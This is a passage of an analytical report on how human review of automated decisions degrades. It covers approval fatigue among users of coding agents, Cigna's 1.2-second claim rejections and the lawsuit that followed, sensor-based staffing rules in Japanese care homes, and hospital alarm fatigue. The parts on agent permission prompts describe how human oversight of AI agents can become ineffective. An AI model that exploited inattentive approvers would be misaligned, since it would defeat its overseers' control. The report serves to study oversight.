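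Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the testers doing badly. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. The decline over a session may not be due to fatigue, because Anthropic doesn't report randomising when the command appeared. Testers who click without reading get through more requests, so those who saw the command late may have been more careless to begin with. Fatigue may have made things worse, but it doesn't explain most of the failure, because 83% approved the command even early in the session.

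Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. The gap may partly reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan, but it also suggests that people look harder at one question they understand than at a long series of technical ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

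*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points to the same two problems. It covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its consequences, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice. For example, a short instruction to run a setup script doesn't show the code inside the script.

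People who are careful in one part of the job are not necessarily careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more of this cursory approval than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action surveyed.

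The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits. But the answers are consistent with a limited capacity for review. The developers had less typing to do and more checking, which many found harder. While 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code.

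Some people who stop approving each request are still paying attention. The Decoder reports usage data in which new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved, with good reason, from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that vendors shouldn't take them as a sign of trust.

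Reviewers who miss an error also tend to be confident in the work they reviewed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

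Participants seemed to review more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task with failed tests, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one trouble-free task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The groups are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. If the result holds up, reviewers who see a long run of good output need reminding to look for defects more often than one might think.

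Better displays have not reliably helped reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for checking an agent's steps. People became more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

None of these experiments isolates caseload. Mackworth's men watched for longer, Wolfe's volunteers saw fewer targets and Skitka's students had an aid, but nobody varied the number of cases per person while keeping the time on duty, the error rate and the machine the same. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't set time limits. Anthropic's comparison of early and late requests comes closer, despite the problems already described, as do hospital studies that time nurses' responses to alarms. The patent research is probably the best guide to the effects of a heavier caseload, because it covers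 a change in the time per case in a real job. A cleaner test, which would not be hard to run, would give the same reviewers the same mix of cases, with a known number of errors, at 10, 20 and 40 an hour.

### Measuring a decline in review

Without a test like that, an organisation has to look for signs of decline in its own records. The most obvious record, the number of approvals, is nearly useless because it barely changes when a reviewer misses more errors. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 cases that contain 20 errors and never reject a correct decision. If her detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the errors she misses double from 4 to 8, but her approvals rise only from 984 to 988.

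| Situation | Errors in 1,000 cases | Detection rate | Overrides | Approvals | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 20 | 80% | 16 | 984 | 4 |
| Hurried review | 20 | 60% | 12 | 988 | 8 |
| Careful review of better software | 15 | 80% | 12 | 988 | 3 |

The override rate, the share of decisions that the reviewer changes, falls from 1.6% to 1.2%. A manager might notice that over many months, but in a single batch of 1,000 cases, the number of overrides would vary by about four either way through luck alone. The last row shows a bigger problem. Careful review of better software produces the same override rate as hurried review of the old software, so a manager who sees overrides fall can't tell which has happened. An override rate close to zero across a large number of cases should still prompt questions, since few systems are that good.

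Time per case is easy to record and more useful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect after finding it, so the figures don't mean that a slower reviewer is twice as good. It is also hard to tell from the time alone what a reviewer was doing. But a falling average is an early warning, and an average below the time it takes to read a file shows that some files weren't read in full.

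Judging reviewers by their keystrokes and clicks could easily be misleading. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught the defect, and 43% when they missed it. They were presumably reading or thinking during that time, but software that scores reviewers by activity would have marked them down for it.

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. It takes many planted errors to distinguish an 80% detection rate from a 60% rate with any confidence. With 20 planted errors, the estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and with 100, by about nine. Planting also makes errors more common, which, based on Wolfe's results, should make reviewers more alert. That is useful in practice,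 but it means the measured rate may be slightly too high. The planted cases also take up review time, which understaffed offices will be the most reluctant to give up.

Few organisations seem to measure much of this. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern about groups of agents. A company that records only approvals would have trouble noticing that its oversight had become saturated.

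### The Cigna claim denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept count of its reviewers' work. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system sent it to a company doctor for rejection.

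Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in one month. Every month the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. The company wanted speed, so it used these counts as a record of productivity, even though they might have exposed the problem.

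Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If each doctor reviewed for 200 hours over the two months, Cigna would have needed 125 doctors for this work alone. Alan Muney, the former executive who built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors. He also argued that the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when unneeded care costs less. The shortage of review came from a decision about costs, and nothing in ProPublica's report suggests that Cigna looked for more doctors and failed to find them.

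Appeals were supposed to catch mistakes, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after the company called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary, though the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, partly because he had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. This is a single case, and no published figure shows how often the system was wrong.

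Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that calling it a way to reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The last point is narrowly true, but patients still had to pay the bills.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that it had followed its plans' rules because its doctors used the tool. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he found that the plans required a medical director to decide on medical necessity, and that reading them to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language. He let some of the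 patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits but gave them a chance to amend those claims. He also dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

That ruling only allowed the case to continue. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters less than the company seems to think, because a doctor who signs without reading has not reviewed the case, whether the machine runs a neural network or a simple list. One more patient left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. A second filing that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), proposed a deadline of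 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients as a class. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the report, no court has decided whether 1.2 seconds counts as a review.

### Whether the law should require a reviewer at all

Cigna's defence is close to what the legal scholar Ben Green warned about in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Citing evidence on automation bias and similar failures, he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to defend an unreliable algorithm can point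 to the person who checks it, which reassures the public without good reason.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her description fits a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a system that usually worked. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless, but Mackworth's research on vigilance had made it predictable that someone in her position would stop watching the road.

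Defenders of oversight accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues even write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. They still want a person involved because developers can't list in advance everything a flexible AI agent might do wrong, so someone has to notice problems while it runs. They propose supporting the reviewer with deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation, training in the signs of fatigue, and regular practice at the underlying work. Most of these measures take more staff time, and rotation needs more people, so they are hardest to provide where reviewers are already scarce.

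Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They point out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for several reasons besides catching errors. A reviewer can also explain a decision, give someone the dignity of a hearing, or slow a process down, so a reviewer who misses many errors may still be useful. That argument doesn't justify the Cigna arrangement, where patients got no hearing and the doctors didn't slow the process down.

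The Cigna case partly supports both sides. The doctor's signature lent medical authority to a decision already determined by a list, and the company relied on that signature in court, as Green would expect. But the patients could challenge the arrangement largely because their plans promised a doctor's decision. If the plans had allowed decisions by software alone, their case would have been much weaker. Elish's prediction has held only in part, because ProPublica named individual doctors, but the defendants in the lawsuit are Cigna companies.

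Green's evidence that reviewers perform poorly is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Showing that the rules have this effect would require knowing what agencies would have done without them. Some would have dropped the algorithm, and others would probably have run it with no reviewer, which Green doesn't propose. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went into use.

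Colorado's rules on proving that a review was real partly address this, but they apply after the decision. None of the laws compared earlier requires a deployer to test its reviewers beforehand at the caseload they will have. A deployer could do so fairly simply by planting errors in the test cases, and the result would give a regulator a reason to object to a plan that leaves each reviewer 15 seconds per case.

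## Bed sensors and minimum staffing in Japanese care homes

Japan requires a similar test of private care homes that want to run with fewer staff than the usual legal minimum. Since 2024, homes with sensors in every room have been able to apply to do this, but they must first complete a trial of at least three months and measure the effect on residents and workers. This in effect lets software replace some of the staff, and the remaining workers have to respond to its alerts.

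### From the bed to the care worker

The typical "care robot", as the equipment is often called, is a sensor connected to a phone rather than a machine that lifts people or talks to them. A 2025 survey by the health ministry (厚生労働省) found monitoring devices in nearly half of residential and overnight facilities, and 56% had software for tasks such as keeping care records. Only 16% had devices that help move a resident out of bed, and 3% had communication devices, the category that includes talking robots.

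The software uses a resident's small movements to estimate whether she is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed. Staff choose in advance which of these changes triggers an alert. They might choose sitting up for a resident who fell last month, but leaving the bed for a neighbour who walks safely. If the first resident sits up at 2.40 a.m., the night worker gets an alert. If the room has a camera, the worker can check the picture and may see that the resident is only reaching for a glass of water. Otherwise the worker has to walk there. A worker who is changing another resident then must finish first, leave him half dressed, or radio a colleague, if one is on duty.

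A care worker oversees a bed sensor twice, when setting its alert threshold and when responding to its alerts. A more sensitive setting gives earlier warnings but also more unnecessary ones, which can cause alarm fatigue.

Night rounds provide a third check. A worker who looks into every room every few hours may notice a resident whom the sensor has not flagged, such as someone lying still but in pain. The health ministry found that, of 2,705 facilities using monitoring devices, 40% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% had made rounds less frequent. A fifth made no regular rounds and visited residents individually, for example when a sensor responded. The ministry's survey oversampled facilities that claim technology-related payments, so the shares among all facilities using these devices may differ.

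Making fewer rounds at night benefits residents because opening a door wakes people. Staff in one set of trials told researchers that residents were livelier by day once nobody disturbed their sleep. One home used to put bells at the foot of the bed to learn when someone was getting up, and a sensor is surely better. But a home that stops its rounds loses its main way of finding out what the sensor misses. Only a third of the facilities with monitoring devices had enough to watch every resident individually.

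Few homes have used the devices to reduce night staff so far. Only 3% of the facilities in the survey had done so.

### The lower staffing floor

The usual minimum is one full-time care worker or nurse, or the equivalent in part-time hours, for every three residents who need care. The 2024 rule lowers this to 0.9 full-time workers for every three residents in approved "specified facilities", most of which are private homes that charge fees. A home with 60 such residents would need 18 full-time posts instead of 20. If each post covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the average number of people on duty falls from about 4.8 to 4.3, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

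To qualify, a home must put monitoring devices in every room, give every care worker a radio or similar device, and use software that handles care records from entry to storage. A resident can ask to have the sensor switched off. The home must also divide the work, usually by giving cleaning and meal service to care assistants. A committee that includes front-line staff must review safety, which covers rest breaks, equipment checks, training, emergency cover by workers who live nearby, and individual visits to residents who need them.

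The home then compares conditions before and after the trial. The health ministry sets four tests:

- Direct care, meaning time spent caring for residents, must take up a larger share of care workers' hours.
- Residents' scores on a short well-being questionnaire and a measure of cognitive function must not get worse.
- Total working hours and overtime must both fall.
- Staff scores on a stress questionnaire must not get worse.

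The home repeats the measurements at least once a year after approval. If it wants to go below the staffing level it reported, it needs a new trial.

This is more than any of the AI oversight laws in Europe or Colorado requires of a deployer. But the trial is oddly designed. It is meant to show that the home can manage with 0.9 workers per three residents, yet the home must still meet the usual minimum of one during the three months. Unless the home keeps extra workers on the payroll but off the floor, the trial tests the equipment at normal staffing and provides little evidence of what happens when staff leave.

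The home may also exclude a resident from the results if that person's scores fell for reasons unrelated to the new way of working. This is reasonable in principle, since very old people decline regardless of staffing, but it lets the home decide what caused its own bad results.

None of the four tests covers alerts, so a home doesn't have to show how many it received, how long staff took to respond, or how many they missed. The tests also leave out falls and pressure ulcers (bedsores). A home where workers took twice as long to reach a resident could still pass if its well-being and stress scores did not worsen.

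A separate rule covers nights in geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation and nursing between hospital and home. Those with more than 40 residents normally need at least two people on duty at night. Since 2024, they have been allowed to average 1.6 if every resident has a sensor, every night worker carries a radio or similar device, and a three-month trial goes well. At least one person must always be present. Special nursing homes, the main public-service homes for people with heavy care needs, were given a similar exception in 2021.

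An average of 1.6 workers over a ten-hour night could leave one worker alone for four hours. Losing the second worker lengthens waits disproportionately, because two people can cover for each other. If calls take six minutes on average and two workers are each busy 30% of the time, the simple queueing model gives an average wait of about 36 seconds. If one of them goes home and calls keep coming at the same rate, the other is busy 60% of the time and the average wait is nine minutes.

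### Why few homes have applied

By the end of November 2025, nine homes run by three companies were using the 0.9 rule. By mid-January 2026, the health ministry counted 27, less than half of one percent of the roughly 6,100 specified facilities.

The survey asked 479 homes why they had not applied. The most common answer, from 39%, was that using several technologies at once was difficult. 38% were not considering staffing at the lower level, and 27% said it was hard to demonstrate the effects on quality and workload. When asked about the future, 27% had no plans to consider applying and 44% didn't know.

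Equipment is probably not the main obstacle to staffing below the normal minimum. Homes can claim a monthly payment for using the same three kinds of technology and showing results. In August 2025, 482 specified facilities claimed it, and by April 2026 the number had risen to 892. So hundreds of homes had the sensors, radios and software, and nearly all of them kept to the normal minimum.

Most homes also have more staff than the law requires. In the fiscal 2023 figures the health ministry uses, specified facilities averaged 2.6 residents per worker, geriatric health facilities 2.2 and special nursing homes 2.0. The usual minimum for all three is one worker for every 3 residents. An average specified facility has about 15% more staff than the minimum, so it could lose several workers without needing permission. A lower minimum matters mainly to homes already close to the old one, and perhaps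 to a home that can't replace someone who resigns.

The few homes that did apply seem to have used the whole concession. Seven of them reported an average of 0.90 workers per three residents. Eight reported average overtime of 1.3 hours a month, compared with 4.0 hours in facilities that claim the higher technology payment, according to the health ministry. Their staff also took more paid leave. These figures are encouraging for anyone worried that lower staffing would exhaust workers. However, the homes are run by just three companies and may have had better managers from the start, and overtime doesn't measure whether anyone reached the resident in time.

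The government is planning for much larger changes. Its targets for specified facilities, geriatric health facilities and special nursing homes are staffing changes of 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040, from fiscal 2023 levels. The definition refers only to the "rate of change". If that means the change in residents per worker, a 33.2% rise would mean about a quarter fewer staff per resident.

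This would take the average specified facility from 2.6 residents per worker to almost 3.5, but the 0.9 rule allows at most 3.3. The target covers the three types of home together, so specified facilities needn't change by the full amount. If they did, the government would have to lower the minimum staffing level again.

### What the ministry's trials found

The best evidence for going further comes from trials in fiscal 2024, for which the health ministry published results from nine specified facilities and one special nursing home. Three of the specified facilities (A to C) had been working on efficiency since the previous year, and six (D to I) were new to it. The last column is calculated from the ministry's ratios.

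| Home | Residents per worker before | Residents per worker after | Change in workers per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.90 | 2.98 | −3% |
| B | 2.83 | 3.02 | −6% |
| C | 2.67 | 2.94 | −9% |
| D | 2.29 | 2.80 | −18% |
| E | 2.74 | 2.82 | −3% |
| F | 2.80 | 3.10 | −10% |
| G | 2.50 | 2.47 | +1% |
| H | 3.00 | 3.10 | −3% |
| I | 2.60 | 3.14 | −17% |
| Special nursing home | 2.7 | 3.00 | −10% |

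All but one of the homes ended with fewer workers per resident. Five of the nine specified facilities were still within the usual limit of three residents per worker at the end, and none reached the 3.3 that the new rule permits. The homes now reporting 0.90 workers per three residents therefore have fewer staff per resident than any home in these results. Across the nine, residents per worker rose by about 8% on average, a quarter of the 2040 target.

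Care workers in homes A to C recorded what they did over five days. The ministry scaled the results to a 480-minute shift, using records from 77 workers in the earlier year and 60 in the later one. Direct care rose from 209.3 to 232.3 minutes. Indirect work other than records and communication fell from 96.4 to 91.6 minutes, and slack time fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes.

In the six new homes, direct care rose similarly, from 233.8 to 251.1 minutes, with records from about 90 workers each time. The share of staff with low stress scores rose from 49% to 56%. In the special nursing home, direct care rose from 257.7 to 277.3 minutes, but the records covered only 17 workers before and 14 after. Several staff there resigned or went on leave during the trial, and managers credited the equipment with keeping care at its previous level and overtime under control.

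These gains are per worker, and each worker had more residents. In the six new homes, direct care per worker per shift rose by 7%, while the number of workers per resident fell by about 8% on average, so each resident received roughly as much direct care as before, or very slightly less. This is a rough calculation because it gives every home equal weight. The per-worker gains therefore don't seem to have given residents more attention, but keeping care roughly steady is still a respectable result for a country that can't find enough care workers.

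The effect on residents is harder to judge. In homes A to C, the share of residents whom staff rated as showing more facial expression rose from 16% to 61%, and the share rated as talking more rose from 17% to 33%. Each survey covered about 195 residents. But the staff knew about the new system and had worked hard to introduce it, so their hopes probably explain part of the rise of 45 percentage points in facial expression.

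The published summaries describe no comparison group of similar homes that made no changes. Without one, the ministry can't separate the effect of sensors from that of care assistants, outside advisers, or the extra effort people make when they are being studied. The homes had also adopted the relaxed rule or planned to, so they were probably keener and better organised than most. Workers also recorded their own times, which is difficult to do accurately while caring for residents.

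### Slack time

On the ministry's forms, slack can include time when a worker is busy, as long as they could respond to a sudden need for care. For example, a worker may have slack while folding towels near the residents' rooms, but not while giving a bath.

In homes A to C, slack fell by 37%, which accounts for well over half of the added direct care. This is the most important number in the time study for oversight, because alerts are unplanned. Direct care benefits the resident who receives it, but it usually makes the worker less available to everyone else.

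The remaining 22.9 minutes are less than 5% of the shift, or about three minutes an hour. If workers could not interrupt any of their other tasks, the average wait for a response in the simple model would be about 65% longer than before.

The real effect was surely smaller. Much direct care consists of things like conversation, which a worker can interrupt when a sensor goes off, and several workers usually share a floor during the day. A sensor may also replace some of the slack, because nobody has to sit within earshot of a resident if the phone will ring. The homes in the trial may even have responded faster than before, but the ministry's tests don't include response times.

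The rule gives homes no reason to protect slack. The ministry already collects the figure each year from homes that claim the higher technology payment, in a column next to direct care. Yet a home passes its trial by increasing the share of time spent on direct care, regardless of where that time comes from. A manager who filled all of the staff's free time with baths and conversation would get an excellent result but have nobody available to respond to an alert.

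In night trials in fiscal 2025, by contrast, staff spent less time on direct care and rounds combined. The health ministry had expected sensors to reduce both, and counted the reduction as a success. Per ten-hour shift, the combined time fell by 102 minutes in special nursing homes, 69 minutes in geriatric health facilities, and 60 minutes in group homes for people with dementia.

The time saved at night could be left as slack, which a lone worker needs most during those hours. Some of it seems to have gone to other work, as staff said they used the time to plan recreation, prepare the unit, do committee work and catch up on paperwork. Most of those tasks are easy to interrupt, so the change may still have helped oversight. But a manager could also see the 102 spare minutes as a reason to employ fewer people at night.

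That figure also comes from 14 workers before the change and 13 after it. The ministry's summary of trials in 141 homes between fiscal 2020 and 2025 gives a much smaller average reduction of about 23 minutes, or 9%. The ministry's list of evidence for the next revision of care fees uses the larger figure. The ministry also reports that in another 42 homes with a sensor for every bed, each worker could handle 38% more residents. A worker with 20 residents would then have 27 or 28 and be responsible for all of their alerts.

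### Whether direct care has to rise

In February 2026 the government's Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform objected to the direct-care test. Some of the newest equipment saves time on direct care itself. Some beds automatically turn residents, which a worker would otherwise have to do, and a special shower can shorten a bath. A home that buys such equipment may fail the test because direct care then takes up a smaller share of the day.

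The council asked the ministry to run trials of such equipment until fiscal 2029. If the trials confirm that it reduces direct care time, the ministry should reconsider the requirement, decide by the end of fiscal 2029 and act in the first half of fiscal 2030. To reduce paperwork sooner, the council also suggested cutting the time study's 24 categories of work, which staff record in ten-minute units every day, to three: direct care, indirect work and everything else. A decision on this is due in fiscal 2026.

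The council is right that minutes of direct care are a poor measure of good care. A resident who sleeps through the night while the bed turns her has lost nothing. The second proposal is more worrying than it looks. "Everything else" would combine slack with rest breaks, so the simplified form would omit the one figure that shows whether staff are free to respond.

If the ministry drops the direct-care test, it will need a replacement, because the test at least keeps homes from spending all the saved time on paperwork. A limit on response times would serve the purpose better, and the sensors presumably log when each alert began. The ministry could also require homes not to reduce spare staff time. Homes would correctly object that this means paying people to wait, but people accept that for firefighters.

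Workers' and patients' representatives have doubts about going further at all. At a March 2026 meeting of the ministry's panel on care fees, Hirayama, who represents the trade union confederation Rengo, objected that too few homes had used the relaxed rule for a proper evaluation, and that staff were anxious about having fewer colleagues and struggled to fill shifts (minutes in 厚生労働省, *第255回社会保障審議会介護給付費分科会*, 2026). Another member, Tamogami, asked for data on all 27 homes and for the final report to include the workers' worries in full.

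Shida, from an association of people with dementia and their families, asked what the changes did for residents. An official replied that a lighter workload could leave more time for direct care and training. Shida pointed out that the ministry had always said this and asked again for an assessment of quality. The official promised to explain later.

Care providers on the panel were more interested in money. A monitoring device costs about 250,000 yen on average, but the median is 150,000 yen. At the median price, equipping 20 beds would cost around three million yen. Subsidies cover much of the purchase but not the upkeep. Higashi, who speaks for geriatric health facilities, said his facility received about 100,000 yen a month in technology payments per 100 beds and spent more than 300,000 yen a month running the equipment. If homes can recover the difference only by employing fewer people,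 more of them may eventually apply for the lower staffing minimum.

The ministry had not proposed a new ratio when it took up the 2027 fee revision in August 2026. In its paper, it asks the panel how to encourage more technology while protecting residents' safety and quality of life. It singles out night-time monitoring because this saved time in the trials, so any further relaxation seems most likely to begin at night. New trials that include homes under the 0.9 rule are running this year, with analysis due in January 2027. Given the council's timetable, the direct-care test will probably stay in place through this revision.

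### Evidence from outside the ministry

Independent economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), using survey data from 2017. They found that homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff.

The economists used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures to estimate how robots affected staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would prove little, because a growing home might buy robots and hire people at the same time. If the subsidies affected staffing only by encouraging homes to buy robots, then differences in staffing between more and less generous prefectures are due to the robots. The method fails if generous prefectures also helped homes to recruit, which is hard to rule out.

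The same three economists later followed homes over time to collect their own data for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). Robot adoption was again associated with more staff and better retention, especially for monitoring devices. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers. Pressure ulcers are a better measure of care than smiles because they develop when nobody turns a resident often enough, and a nurse can examine them.

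This research gives little support to the fear that homes buy sensors in order to dismiss staff. But the data come from a period when a specified facility could not use sensors to lower its daytime staffing minimum. Homes that bought them still had to employ one worker for every three residents, and may have bought them to make the job more attractive. Since 2024, the law has allowed homes to use sensors to qualify for a lower minimum, which gives them a different reason to buy. The low number of applications suggests that the old pattern still holds, though it may not if the minimum drops further or recruitment gets much harder.

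For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork around 2017 in a Japanese care home that was trying out a lifting machine, a robotic seal and the humanoid robot Pepper. The machines created work for staff, who had to fetch, clean and charge them and watch the residents who were using them. Staff soon stopped using the lifting machine, which was cumbersome to move from room to room. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and get the residents to join in.

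A bed sensor is much less trouble than any of these because it stays under the mattress, which helps explain why so many homes have one. Still, someone has to check it for faults, adjust the thresholds when a resident's condition changes and respond when it goes off, and the purchase price doesn't cover this labour. Wright's observations are from one home and older machines, so they can't show whether sensors save time overall, but they are a reason to count the tasks sensors add as well as the ones they remove.

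### The American attempt to raise the floor

The United States tried the opposite policy at almost the same time. In May 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid published *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. The rule would have required homes to keep a registered nurse on site at all times and provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. The agency planned to phase in these requirements over several years, giving rural homes more time.

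Japan's minimum looks low by comparison. One full-time worker on a 40-hour week for every three residents provides 1.9 hours per resident per day, and 0.9 of a worker for every three provides 1.7. The comparison is slightly unfair because American nursing homes take many patients straight from hospital. Japan's special nursing homes actually average two residents per worker, which provides about 2.9 hours.

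The shortage of workers that led Japan to relax its staffing rule was also a problem for the American one. The agency estimated that 79% of nursing homes would have to hire more staff. Homes could apply for an exemption if the local supply of nursing staff was at least 20% below the national average and they had tried in good faith to recruit. Like Colorado's draft on human review, the rule thus allowed exemptions for employers with the fewest people available.

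The US minimum staffing rule for nursing homes never took full effect. In April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down its hourly minimums and round-the-clock nurse requirement, ruling that the agency that issued it had no authority to require more than the eight hours of registered nursing a day that Congress had set. A judge in Iowa reached a similar conclusion in June. In July, Congress blocked enforcement until late 2034, and in December the agency repealed the standards.

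American homes are again under the older federal rules, which require a registered nurse for eight hours a day, a licensed nurse at all times, and "sufficient" staff to meet residents' needs. A home could install a sensor under every bed without first running a trial, and an inspector would have to decide whether one aide was sufficient to respond to the alerts.

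## Hospital alarms and the nurses who answer them

Hospitals have dealt with constant alerts for decades, and researchers there have measured how many alarms each worker gets and how long workers take to respond, both of which Japan's care-home trials left out. Most hospital monitors use simple rules rather than AI, but the nurse is on the loop, much as a care worker with bed sensors is.

### What makes a monitor sound

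A bedside monitor takes readings from electrodes on the patient's chest, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen and, for very sick patients, a pressure line in an artery. Its simplest alarms go off when a reading crosses a limit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) studied San Francisco intensive care units where the default was an alarm when the heart rate went below 50 or above 130 for a few seconds. The monitor also runs software that checks for dangerous rhythms and triggers a "pause" alarm after three seconds without a detectable heartbeat. A loose electrode triggers a technical alarm because the monitor has lost its signal.

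Heart-monitoring software can easily mistake a patient's movement for a dangerous heart rhythm. When a patient brushes his teeth, the motion shakes the electrodes, and the resulting trace can look like ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can lead to cardiac arrest.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that manufacturers purposely choose monitor settings with low specificity, so the alarm often sounds for patients who are fine. This choice makes sense for the manufacturer, because a missed cardiac arrest can kill someone and end in a lawsuit, while an unnecessary alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time and costs the manufacturer nothing.

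Emergencies are also rare, so most alarms are unnecessary even when a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a ward's monitors cover 10,000 five-minute periods, and a patient needs help in 10 of them. If the monitors catch all 10 but also sound in 5% of the other periods, the nurses get about 500 unnecessary alarms, and only about 2% of alarms need action. Halving that 5% rate would still leave about 25 unnecessary alarms for every useful one.

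Researchers call an alarm *non-actionable* if it needs no response. Some of these alarms are false, and others signal a real but harmless change, such as a brief dip in blood oxygen that corrects itself.

### Alarms per nurse per hour

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled one of six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak heart signal produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the false-alarm rate for a typical patient may be quite different.

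Even the true alarms seldom required treatment. The researchers found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

The number of alarms per nurse follows from the rate per bed:

alarms per nurse per hour = alarms per bed per day × patients per nurse ÷ 24

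At the San Francisco rate, a nurse with two patients gets 15.6 audible alarms an hour, or about one every four minutes. A third patient raises this to 23.4, or about one every two and a half minutes. If each alarm takes a minute, the time she spends on alarms rises from 16 to 23 minutes an hour. The table repeats the calculation with newer figures from a Berlin hospital.

| Intensive care units | Alarms per bed per day | Per nurse per hour, two patients | Per nurse per hour, three patients |
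|---|---|---|---|
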